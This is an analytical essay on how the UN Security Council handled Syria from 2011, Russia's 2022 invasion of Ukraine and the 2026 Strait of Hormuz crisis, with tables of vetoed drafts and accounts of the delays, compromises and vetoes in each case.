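Security Council Report's *Update Report* records that the Council first discussed Syria on 26 April and could not agree even on a press statement. It held its first open meeting the next day, which makes agenda time 43 days, counted from 15 March. B. Lynn Pascoe, the UN's head of political affairs, told members that security forces had probably killed between 350 and 400 protesters and that reliable sources described artillery fire against civilians in Deraa. According to the United Nations' *Under-Secretary-General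 for Political Affairs Briefs Security Council on Syria* (2011), Russia's delegate replied that the situation did not threaten international peace and security. The objection was legal as well as political, because the Council could not use Chapter VII without such a threat.

By June, supporters of a resolution condemning the crackdown had the nine votes they needed, Security Council Report found. But China and Russia insisted that the matter was internal, Brazil, India and South Africa were also wary, and nobody called a vote. The Council first reacted formally on 3 August, day 141, three days after the army had killed about 100 people in the city of Hama. It issued a presidential statement condemning "widespread violations of human rights and the use of force against civilians". Lebanon, an elected member with close ties to Damascus, could have blocked the statement. The United Nations'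 *Security Council, in Statement, Condemns Syrian Authorities* (2011) shows that Lebanon instead let the Council's president read it out and then dissociated itself from the text, in a meeting that lasted five minutes.

Later that month Britain circulated a much stronger draft, with an arms embargo, a travel ban and a freeze on the assets of Assad and other leading figures. Russia objected, other members had reservations, and the European sponsors took the sanctions out. The revised draft contained a condemnation, a demand that the violence stop, and a promise to consider "options" after 30 days, including sanctions under Article 41. On 4 October, day 203, nine members voted for it and four abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it.

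### Counting the vetoes

SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) lists 18 vetoed drafts on Syria. Russia vetoed all of them and China vetoed ten. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's official list gives the same dates, but it files most of the vetoes under "Middle East", together with a Russian veto of 26 February 2018 that concerned Yemen, so counting by that heading can give 19. Press counts from earlier years are lower because they predate some of the vetoes. No member has vetoed a draft on Syria since July 2023.

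| Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct 2011 | Condemn the crackdown, hint at sanctions | 9–2–4 | Russia, China |
| 4 Feb 2012 | Back an Arab League plan for a political transition | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 19 July 2012 | Threaten sanctions over the army's use of heavy weapons | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
| 22 May 2014 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
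| 8 Oct 2016 | Halt the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | Call a seven-day truce in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | Russia, China |
| 28 Feb 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 Apr 2017 | Demand cooperation with an inquiry into a gas attack | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 Oct 2017 | Extend the chemical weapons investigation | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 Nov 2017 | Extend the investigation (second attempt) | 11–2–2 | Russia |
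| 17 Nov 2017 | Extend the investigation by 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 Apr 2018 | Create a new investigation | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 Sept 2019 | Call a ceasefire in Idlib | 12–2–1 | Russia, China |
| 20 Dec 2019 | Extend cross-border aid for a year | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 7 July 2020 | Extend aid for a year through two crossings | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 10 July 2020 | Extend aid for six months through two crossings | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
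| 8 July 2022 | Extend aid for a year through one crossing | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 11 July 2023 | Extend aid for nine months through one crossing | 13–1–1 | Russia |

Russia cast 41 vetoes between 1990 and September 2025, 18 of them on drafts about Syria. Ten of China's 18 vetoes in that period were also on Syria. Each of the Syria drafts that Russia vetoed received at least nine votes, so it would have passed without a veto. China abstained every time Russia vetoed one alone.

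### The quarrel over Libya

On 17 March 2011, two days after the first Syrian protests, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China abstained and let the resolution pass. NATO then bombed Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's forces for months. Rebels had driven him from his capital by the time the Council first voted on Syria.

Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, told the Council on 4 October that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. There, he said, a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade of western Libya, and he was alarmed to hear NATO describe this as a model. He also called the draft's tone accusatory and complained that its sponsors had ignored Russia's proposal to rule out military intervention. Li Baodong of China argued that sanctions might make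 matters worse and that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty. Resentment over Libya went beyond the two vetoing states. South Africa had voted for the Libya resolution, and its ambassador now said that governments had abused Council texts and far exceeded their mandates.

The sponsors replied that they had already given way on every point. Mark Lyall Grant of Britain said they had removed the sanctions, called on all sides to reject violence and cited Article 41 to show that any later step would be non-military. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011) paraphrases Susan Rice, the American ambassador, as calling the Libya argument "a ruse by those who would rather sell arms to the Syrian regime".

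The next draft partly tested the argument. In February 2012 Morocco proposed that the Council back an Arab League plan for a political transition. The text contained no sanctions, and its preamble stated that nothing in it authorized force under Article 42. India and South Africa, which had abstained in October, now voted in favour, as did every other member except Russia and China. Churkin objected this time that the draft sent an "unbalanced" message, did not deal with attacks by armed groups, and came from governments pushing for regime change. The last complaint had some basis, since the Arab League wanted Assad to hand power to his deputy. France's ambassador answered that the sponsors had spent ten months denying any plan to overthrow the regime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012).

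In July the sponsors proposed a resolution under Chapter VII that would have given Assad's government ten days to stop using heavy weapons in towns and pull its troops back, or face the threat of sanctions. DW's *China, Russia veto sanctions* (2012) reported that Russia and China argued this could lead to a NATO campaign like the one in Libya. Portugal replied that the sanctions would not have been automatic, and Britain said the draft did not invoke any power to use force. Churkin said the sponsors could have explicitly excluded military intervention but had not. The UN's summary of the July meeting, also titled *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), shows that neither side expected the draft to pass. France's ambassador said the sponsors had called the vote knowing it would be vetoed, because they would not be "accomplices to false diplomatic action".

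NATO's bombing of Libya seems to explain the elected members' votes on Syria better than Russia's. India and South Africa supported the text once it ruled out force. Russia still opposed it, and in later years vetoed truces, investigations and food convoys that could not have been turned into an air war. Russia had also taken this position before the Libya bombing. The UK government's paper on vetoes records that Russia and China blocked drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008 because they saw no threat to international peace there. Russia continued to approve force elsewhere, voting in December 2012 for an African-led mission in Mali, whose government had asked for help. But it consistently refused to support pressure on a government it wanted to keep in power. Libya gave Russia an argument that other states found persuasive, and probably also hardened a view it already held.

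### Could the vetoed drafts have stopped the killing?

None of the 18 drafts would have authorized force. Only one, the draft of February 2017, would have imposed sanctions immediately. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes Undermine Accountability for Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2017), it would have targeted officials and organizations linked to chemical attacks, banned sales of arms and of chemicals intended as weapons, and set up a panel of experts. The other drafts would have issued condemnations or demands, set up investigations, referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, or provided for humanitarian aid.

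The resolutions that did pass give an idea of what a condemnation or a demand could achieve. In early 2012 Kofi Annan, the joint envoy of the UN and the Arab League, negotiated a six-point peace plan that Russia and China supported. Resolution 2042 of 14 April, day 396, sent an advance team of 30 unarmed observers, the first of whom reached Damascus within two days. A week later resolution 2043 raised the limit to 300. Both votes were unanimous. By 16 June, after about two months of observation, the mission's commander, General Robert Mood, had suspended its work because combatants were deliberately targeting the observers. The Council extended the mission once more, the day after the July veto, and it closed on 19 August.

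The Aleppo drafts of 2016 faced a further difficulty because Russian aircraft had been bombing in Syria since September 2015. A French and Spanish text to halt the bombing of the city was therefore partly aimed at Russia's own air force, and Russia would have had to comply voluntarily with a resolution it had just voted against. The same was true of Idlib, the last large opposition area, where a government offensive begun in 2019 displaced half a million people in four months. The Express Tribune's *Russia's 13th veto of a UN resolution since the Syrian conflict* (2019) quotes the sponsors of a ceasefire resolution for Idlib calling their text "purely humanitarian". Russia objected that it made no exception for operations against terrorists.

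The vetoes still mattered, since the drafts were weak partly because their sponsors expected a veto. The British proposal of August 2011 included a binding arms embargo, which would have made it unlawful for Russia and Iran to keep arming Assad. Russia was never going to vote for it, and it is doubtful that either country would have obeyed it. But the embargo was the measure with the best chance of affecting the war, and it does not appear in any table of vetoes because negotiators dropped it before a vote.

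The vetoes may also have influenced Assad's own conduct. After the first four, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect argued that each one had strengthened impunity and encouraged the spread of war crimes. The rising death toll is consistent with that claim. Britain's ambassador put the dead at almost 3,000 civilians in October 2011 and about 6,000 people in February 2012, and at the third veto, in July, members cited totals of between 14,000 and 17,000. But the violence was also growing because soldiers were defecting and outside powers were arming both sides, and the observers' brief presence did not reverse it. The death tolls therefore don't show how much of the increase was due to the vetoes.

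The failure to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court in May 2014 was a clearer loss. Syria had not joined the court, so prosecutors needed a referral from the Council to investigate crimes there. Thirteen members supported one, but Russia and China vetoed it, saying it would make a political settlement harder. Russia also accused Britain, France and the United States of hypocrisy for not wanting the court to examine war crimes in Iraq, as *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* (2018) recounts. A referral would not have protected anyone that summer, since international trials take years, and the General Assembly later created a body to collect evidence without the Council.

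### Thirty-seven days from Ghouta to resolution 2118

Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while British and French intelligence could confirm only a few hundred deaths. A UN team of chemical weapons inspectors was already in Damascus to investigate earlier attacks, but took five days to reach the site. The Council met in closed consultations on the day of the attack, after which its president only expressed concern orally.

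For the next two and a half weeks, national governments and legislatures made the important decisions. President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and the United States now prepared to strike. On 28 August Britain showed the other permanent members a draft authorizing "all necessary measures" to protect Syrians from chemical weapons. Russia opposed it, and Britain never put it to a vote. The next day the House of Commons rejected British participation by 285 votes to 272. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress for approval. Support there soon looked doubtful.

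On 9 September a journalist in London asked the American secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but would not. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly proposed that Syria give up the weapons, and Syria welcomed the idea. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva with their weapons experts and announced a framework on 14 September. Syria would declare its stockpile within a week, inspectors would finish their first visits by November, and all weapons and equipment would be gone by the middle of 2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

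The Council needed 13 more days, mostly to settle what would happen if Syria cheated. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, approved the destruction schedule. A few hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the schedule binding. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. By the start of November they had confirmed that Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, four and a half months late.

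So decision time, from Ghouta to resolution 2118, was 37 days, and deployment time was four. Decision time rises to 192 days if the count starts on 19 March 2013, when a suspected sarin attack killed about two dozen people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Council did nothing about that attack, or about the United States' conclusion in June that Assad's forces had used sarin on a small scale several times.

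Two things were new by September: the number of dead at Ghouta and the threat of an American attack. Russia wanted to protect Assad from the strike, and a deal to remove his chemical weapons would do that and leave him in office. Obama wanted the weapons gone and was reluctant to fight a war that Congress might not authorize. Neither government wanted jihadist groups to capture sarin. Assad gave up a weapon he could fight without and gained standing as a partner in its removal. Because he consented, no country had to supply troops. The negotiators could also rely on an existing treaty and a trained inspectorate.

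It is hard to say how much the threat of force contributed, because Congress might well have voted against a strike. But Russia could not be sure that Obama would then hold back, and Syria admitted to having a stockpile and agreed to give it up only when an attack seemed days away. Most lawyers also consider the threat behind the Council's quickest decision on Syria unlawful, because the Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, and the United States had neither an authorization nor a claim of self-defence.

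### What the resolution left unenforced

Kerry had wanted penalties written into the text, and Lavrov had refused. Under the compromise, the Council decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria broke the resolution or if anyone used chemical weapons there. But imposing any measures required a second resolution, which Russia could veto.

Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014. Syria was allowed to keep chlorine because it has ordinary industrial uses, but using it as a weapon breaks the treaty. OPCW investigators had a mandate to establish whether an attack had happened, but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's vote, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. By the end of 2016 the JIM had attributed three chlorine attacks to government forces and one mustard gas attack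 to the jihadist group Islamic State. These findings met the condition in resolution 2118 for imposing measures. A draft resolution of 28 February 2017 would have imposed them, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia called the evidence inadequate.

Five weeks later, on 4 April, an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Syria had supposedly surrendered all its sarin three years before. Three days after the attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase from which it said the aircraft had flown, without asking for the Council's authorization. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that Syria hand over flight logs and give investigators access to its bases.

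The JIM's mandate was due to end in November. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, saying that the Council should first see the JIM's report on Khan Shaykhun. The report came two days later and blamed the Syrian government. Russia then attacked the investigators' methods and vetoed an American proposal to renew the mandate on 16 November and a Japanese proposal the next day to extend it by 30 days for negotiations. The JIM ceased to exist. Russia had helped create it but could end it alone, because the mandate had an expiry date and a single veto could block its renewal.

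On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, a besieged town in Ghouta. Three days later Russia vetoed an American draft for a new investigation. A Russian alternative, which would have left the Council to judge who was guilty, fell short of nine votes. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to the chemical programme. Britain defended the strikes as humanitarian intervention, a legal justification that few other states accept. Russia asked the Council the same day to condemn the strikes as aggression, but its draft got three votes.

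The strikes were fast, but it is less clear that they were effective. The first did not prevent the attack on Douma. Investigators confirmed no comparable attack after the second, but by then the government had retaken most of the areas where it had used gas. Work to identify those responsible resumed outside the Security Council in June 2018, when the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine on Douma.

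Resolution 2118 therefore removed most of a large arsenal that Assad could otherwise have used, but it did not stop him from keeping or rebuilding some of it. After his fall, the OPCW listed more than 100 sites, beyond those his government had declared, that might have been involved in the programme. The resolution also did not limit the rest of the war. By the UN's count, more than 100,000 people had already died when the Council adopted it, nearly all from conventional weapons.

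### Aid across the border

In the war's early years UN agencies needed the Syrian government's permission to send aid to opposition areas, and it often refused. Resolution 2165 of 14 July 2014 ended that requirement for four border crossings, two from Turkey, one from Iraq and one from Jordan. The agencies then only had to notify the government. All fifteen Council members, including Russia, voted for the resolution. Decision time was a little over three years from the first protests. Deployment time was ten days, measured to the first convoy's crossing from Turkey.

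The authorization ran for 180 days, and the Council had to keep renewing it. As Assad regained territory, Russia argued more firmly that aid should go through Damascus. On 20 December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension. With the mandate about to lapse in midwinter, the other members accepted a Russian compromise on 10 January 2020 that allowed two crossings for six months. In July, Russia and China vetoed two more drafts within four days, and the Council settled for a single crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, which served an area where about four million people lived. In July 2022, Russia vetoed a one-year renewal and got six months instead.

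The vetoes of 2011 and 2012 left things as they were, but these threatened to stop convoys that were already running. The sponsors therefore had to return within days with a draft that conceded more, while Russia could wait. Russia kept winning concessions this way until 11 July 2023, when it vetoed a nine-month extension proposed by Brazil and Switzerland. Its own six-month draft received two votes, and neither side gave way.

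Assad's position had also improved by then. Security Council Report noted that the Arab League, which had suspended Syria in 2011, decided on 7 May to readmit it. Two days after the veto, Assad's government offered to let the UN use the Bab al-Hawa crossing, and convoys resumed in September after the UN and the government agreed on terms. People in the north-west still received food, but deliveries through the crossing now required the consent of the government that had been bombing them.

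### The Council after Assad

In December 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2254, a plan for a new constitution and for elections within 18 months. Assad ignored it for nine years. In late November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, broke out of Idlib. They took Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Nine days later the Council issued a press statement calling for an inclusive political process based on the principles of resolution 2254.

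The members then agreed much more easily. When fighters aligned with the new government killed more than a thousand people on the coast in March 2025, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority, the United States and Russia drafted a presidential statement together. The Council issued it on 14 March, eight days after the violence began, whereas the equivalent statement in 2011 had taken 141 days. In August 2025 the Council issued another, on killings in the southern province of Sweida.

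The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had been on the Council's terrorism sanctions list since 2013. On 6 November 2025, four days before he visited the White House, the Council removed him and his interior minister from the list through resolution 2799, which the United States had drafted. China abstained, citing worries about foreign fighters in Syria. Russia, which was sheltering Assad, voted in favour.

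## Ukraine 2022 and the Strait of Hormuz 2026: permanent members at war

Russia, which had used its veto over Syria mainly to protect an ally, used it to protect itself after invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by cutting off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Council could not order Russia to stop its war in Ukraine, and during the Iran war the support of eleven members was not enough for it even to encourage naval escorts through the strait.

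### In session when the invasion began

The Council had ample warning about Ukraine. By January 2022 Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near the border. When the United States asked for a public meeting on 31 January, Russia tried to prevent it but lost the procedural vote by ten to two, with three abstentions. On 17 February the United States told the Council that it expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings in Moscow, claim that Russian speakers needed protection, and then attack, first with cyberattacks and then with bombs and tanks. Russia called such predictions hysterical. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin recognized the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine, and ordered troops into them. The Council met that night.

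The Council met again two days later, for the fourth time in under a month. The meeting opened at 9.35 p.m. on 23 February in New York, which was 4.35 a.m. on the 24th in Kyiv. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told members that he had been wrong to disbelieve earlier rumours of Russian action, and he appealed to Putin to hold his troops back. At about 10 p.m., while ambassadors were still speaking, Putin announced a "special military operation" on television. According to the verbatim record in the UN Security Council's *8974th meeting* (2022), Norway's ambassador was the first to mention the announcement. Several later speakers still urged restraint.

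Russia held the Council's presidency that month, so its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, chaired the meeting. Speaking for Russia, he confirmed that Putin had decided on the operation and justified it under Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence. Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, asked him to telephone the Russian foreign minister and then state on the record that Russian troops were not shelling Ukrainian cities. Kyslytsya said that if Nebenzia could not do so, he should give up the chair. Nebenzia replied that he did not intend to wake the minister. Before the meeting closed at 11 p.m., Albania's ambassador reported explosions in Kyiv.

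Agenda time was zero because the Council was already discussing Ukraine when the invasion began. A permanent member had read out a warning to the Council a week earlier, whereas in Rwanda's case officials had kept the most important warning from it. Most of what the Ukraine warning predicted had happened by the time Putin spoke. Members who doubted it lost some time to prepare, but believing it would not have given them a way to stop Russia.

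### From the veto to the General Assembly

The Council met to vote on a draft resolution from the United States and Albania at 5.10 p.m. on 25 February, about 43 hours after Putin's announcement. The draft deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of the Charter's ban on force. Under it, the Council would also have decided that Russia must stop using force, withdraw all its troops at once and reverse its recognition of the two regions, and this decision would have been legally binding. But the draft contained no sanctions and did not authorize anyone to help Ukraine. Its sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII and changed "condemns" to "deplores" to make it easier for China to abstain.

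Eleven members voted for the draft resolution, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* records Russia's complaint that the draft ignored the shelling of Donetsk and Luhansk since 2014 and Ukraine's failure to carry out the Minsk agreements, which were meant to settle that conflict. The Emirati ambassador called the result a foregone conclusion. Brazil's ambassador said that even a different text would not have let the Council do its job, which seems right, because a draft Russia would accept could not have included a demand that it leave Ukraine.

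Norway argued that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained. But that duty probably did not apply, because it covers peaceful settlement, and an order to end an invasion looks more like enforcement, even without a reference to Chapter VII. Kyslytsya also invoked a rule of procedure under which the Council's president should step aside when a question directly concerns his own country, but Nebenzia continued to preside.

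On Sunday 27 February, the Council met again to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly, a short-notice session usually held because the Council is deadlocked. The vote was the same as on Friday, with eleven in favour, Russia against and three abstentions. This time the draft passed, as resolution 2623, because the decision was procedural and could not be vetoed. The Council had last called such a session in 1982. The meeting took 55 minutes (UN Security Council, *8980th meeting*, 2022). Albania's ambassador said the five-line text was of historic importance. Nebenzia answered that the UN's founders had never meant the Council to impose decisions on a permanent member, and that the veto was "not a privilege but a tool for ensuring the balance of interests".

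Resolution 2623 only moved the debate to the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia stop using force and withdraw immediately, completely and unconditionally. Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against. The United Arab Emirates, which had abstained twice in the Council, voted in favour, while China and India abstained again. The demand was close to the one Russia had vetoed five days earlier, but the Assembly, unlike the Council, can only recommend action to states on matters of peace and security.

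Ukraine also went to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. On 16 March the court voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations. The order was legally binding, but Russia ignored it. Under the Charter, a state that wants a court judgment enforced has to turn to the Security Council.

### Sanctions and arms without an authorization

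Governments that wanted to help Ukraine did not wait for the Security Council, because they did not need its approval to impose their own sanctions or arm a state under attack.

| Date (2022) | Sanctions | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February | First British, American and EU sanctions over Donetsk and Luhansk; Germany suspends approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline | |
| 24–25 February | The United States restricts Russia's largest banks and technology exports; EU leaders agree a second package; Western governments freeze Putin's assets | The United States approves a further $350 million in military aid |
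| 26 February | Western governments agree to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and to block the central bank's reserves | Germany promises 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles |
| 28 February | The EU bans transactions with Russia's central bank | The EU agrees to spend €500 million on military aid, most of it for weapons |

By the day the emergency session opened, these governments had immobilized roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves, and the EU had agreed for the first time to pay for lethal weapons for a country at war. They could move this quickly partly because they had been preparing sanctions since the autumn, when American intelligence first warned of an invasion. The same warning had made no difference in the Council.

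China and India did not join these sanctions, and India, which had bought little Russian oil, became one of Russia's largest customers within months. A Council embargo under Article 41 would have required both to stop buying. It is doubtful that they would have obeyed, but shippers, insurers and banks everywhere would have had to take account of a binding ban. Some governments also thought the measures unwise. Brazil voted for resolution 2623, but warned at the same meeting that arms deliveries and selective sanctions could widen the war and disrupt supplies of wheat and fertilizer, with a strong risk of famine.

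No government sent troops to fight for Ukraine, although Article 51 would have allowed it. NATO's members had already ruled out fighting Russia directly when Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert on the morning of 27 February. Even if the Council had authorized force, probably no government would have used it. The veto prevented binding sanctions and a binding order to withdraw, but Russia's nuclear weapons did more than the veto to keep foreign armies out.

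### Resolution 2774 and its omissions

The Council first agreed on a substantive statement about the war on 6 May 2022, day 71. The statement expressed deep concern about peace and security in Ukraine and supported Guterres's efforts to find a peaceful solution. To get Russia's consent, the drafters avoided the words "war", "conflict" and "invasion".

In September, Russia held what it called referendums in four occupied regions of Ukraine, and on the 30th Putin signed treaties annexing them. The Council voted that day on a draft from the United States and Albania that would have declared the referendums invalid, called on states not to recognize any change to Ukraine's borders and again decided that Russia must withdraw. Ten members voted in favour, Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Once again the Council had voted fast enough, but the veto prevented a decision.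 The General Assembly condemned the annexations twelve days later by 143 votes to five, with 35 abstentions.

The Council adopted its first substantive resolution on the war on 24 February 2025, three years to the day after the invasion. The United States, now under President Donald Trump, wanted to broker a settlement and had drafted a text that Russia could support. Resolution 2774 passed by ten votes to none, with Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia abstaining. It mourned the loss of life, implored "a swift end to the conflict" (quoted in Global Issues, *Ukraine*, 2026) and urged a lasting peace.

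The resolution did not identify Russia as the invader, affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity, call for a Russian withdrawal or set a date for a ceasefire. European members proposed amendments to add some of these points, but the amendments failed. Security Council Report counts two Russian vetoes of amendments to the draft. Britain and France could have vetoed the resolution but let it pass. On the same day in the General Assembly, the United States voted with Russia against a text from Ukraine and its European allies that called for a Russian withdrawal.

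The 1,096 days to resolution 2774 are a misleading measure of decision time, because the resolution authorized nothing and its verb, "implores", creates no obligation. The deadlock ended because the United States changed its aims, and the sponsors gave up everything Russia had vetoed in 2022. A year later Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, was still asking for concrete steps to reduce the fighting.

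### Hormuz: from "all necessary means" to encouragement

The Council had not authorized the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. It attacked commercial ships and reportedly laid mines. It first signalled that it would close the Strait of Hormuz completely, but later let through ships it considered "non-hostile". Ship transits fell by more than 90 per cent, according to the United Nations (2026).

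The Council agreed on an initial response on 11 March, day 11, when it adopted resolution 2817, sponsored by Bahrain. The resolution condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on seven neighbouring countries, called on Iran to stop them and described its actions in the strait as a threat to international peace. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution did not authorise anyone to compel Iran to stop, and Iran continued its attacks.

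Bahrain, an elected member and the home port of the US Fifth Fleet, then tried to get that permission. It circulated a first draft on 21 March, working closely with the other Gulf monarchies and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes what happened to the draft.

| Version | What the draft would have done |
|---|---|
| First draft, 21 March | Authorize states under Chapter VII to use "all necessary means" in and around the strait, with no end date, and threaten sanctions |
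| Third revision | Keep the authorization but drop the explicit reference to Chapter VII |
| Fourth revision | Limit the authorization to the strait and adjacent waters, and add a time limit of at least six months |
| Text for a vote on 3 April | Authorize "all defensive means necessary" |
| Sixth revision, 6 April | Authorize nothing; "strongly encourage" states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships |

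Bahrain negotiated by silence procedure, under which a sponsor treats a text as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. China and Russia objected twice. They argued that the draft would legitimize force without clear limits and ignored the causes of the crisis, and they urged Bahrain to drop it. France, with support from Greece, also objected because it wanted any authorization limited to defence, so at one point three of the five permanent members opposed the text. France had also written its own draft, which it showed to a few members but never formally proposed. Bahrain later added parts of it to its text, including an appeal for de-escalation and a return to diplomacy.

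The vote slipped by several days. Security Council Report writes that UN staff issued the text in blue on 2 April for a vote the next day, and that Bahrain then postponed it to keep negotiating. Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the vote moved from Thursday 2 April to Friday and then to an unspecified date, while the Associated Press expected it on Saturday. During the postponement, Bahrain gave up the authorization itself, which had been its main request two weeks earlier.

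The Council voted on 7 April, day 38 of the war and 17 days after the first draft. Bahrain held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. Eleven members voted in favour, including Britain, France, the United States and all three African members, according to the voting list in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). China and Russia vetoed the draft, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained.

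### Why the concessions did not work

Bahrain had weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain, but both vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that almost every paragraph contained "unbalanced, inaccurate and confrontational elements". According to JURIST's *UN Security Council vetoes resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected that the draft failed to capture the root causes of the conflict. Both governments were referring to the American and Israeli attack. Iran's ambassador said the draft would "punish the victim". The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused China and Russia of siding with a regime that wanted to intimidate the Gulf into submission. Bahrain's foreign minister said the vote showed the world that states could threaten international waterways without any decisive response from the Council.

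The first draft gave China and Russia good reason for concern. It would have let any state use force around the strait for as long as it liked, and one of the states most likely to do so was already bombing Iran. After Libya, neither China nor Russia trusted Western governments to stay within a protection mandate. The United States and Britain had also argued in 2003 that Council resolutions more than a decade old justified their invasion of Iraq. A cautious government could conclude that states might later treat even a loosely worded text as authorization to use force.

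The veto of the final text is harder to defend on these grounds. By then the draft did not authorize force. It described the efforts it encouraged as defensive and asked states to respect international humanitarian law. China and Russia had also let resolution 2817 pass with a similar finding that Iran's actions threatened international peace. But the draft still encouraged states to "deter attempts" to close the strait, and Russia thought that was enough to justify a veto. Its deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, told the General Assembly on 16 April that removing Chapter VII and "all necessary means" had not solved the problem, and that the text would have been a "carte blanche" for further aggression, according to UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026).

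Russia and China may not have wanted the Council to take the American side in a war that the United States had started. Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes their alternative draft, which called on "all parties" to stop attacking civilians and supported freedom of navigation without naming Hormuz. If that was their reason, their dispute with Bahrain was mostly about who was to blame, which no change to the rules for naval escorts could settle. Bahrain then gained nothing by giving up its authorization, and might have done as well to call a vote on a stronger text in March.

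The vetoed text would have had little practical effect. Countries are already allowed to escort their own merchant ships, and Gulf states under attack may defend themselves and ask others for help. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, doubted that the resolution would have affected the war even if the Council had adopted it. The original draft could have mattered more, because a clear mandate would have removed America's allies' legal objections to joining the multinational naval coalition Trump had called for. Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain were all cautious, and some said outright that they would not join enforcement operations. They might have stayed out even with a mandate, because few governments wanted to sail into a war zone.

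### What followed the Hormuz vote

Trump had threatened to attack Iran's power plants and bridges if it did not reopen the strait by a deadline that fell hours after the vote. On the day of the vote, he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Waltz told the Council that the result did not restrict the United States from acting in self-defence or in defence of its allies. He was right in the sense that a failed draft changes no one's legal position, so the American campaign was neither more nor less lawful than before.

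By the Assembly's debate on 16 April, there had been a temporary ceasefire, and Iran and the United States were negotiating. Fu Cong said China's veto had created favourable conditions for both. This is difficult to check. The final text would not have authorized any attack that might have upset the talks, and Trump's ultimatum had given both governments a more pressing reason to negotiate. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, had warned before the vote that a resolution could disrupt negotiations, so the argument was at least not an afterthought.

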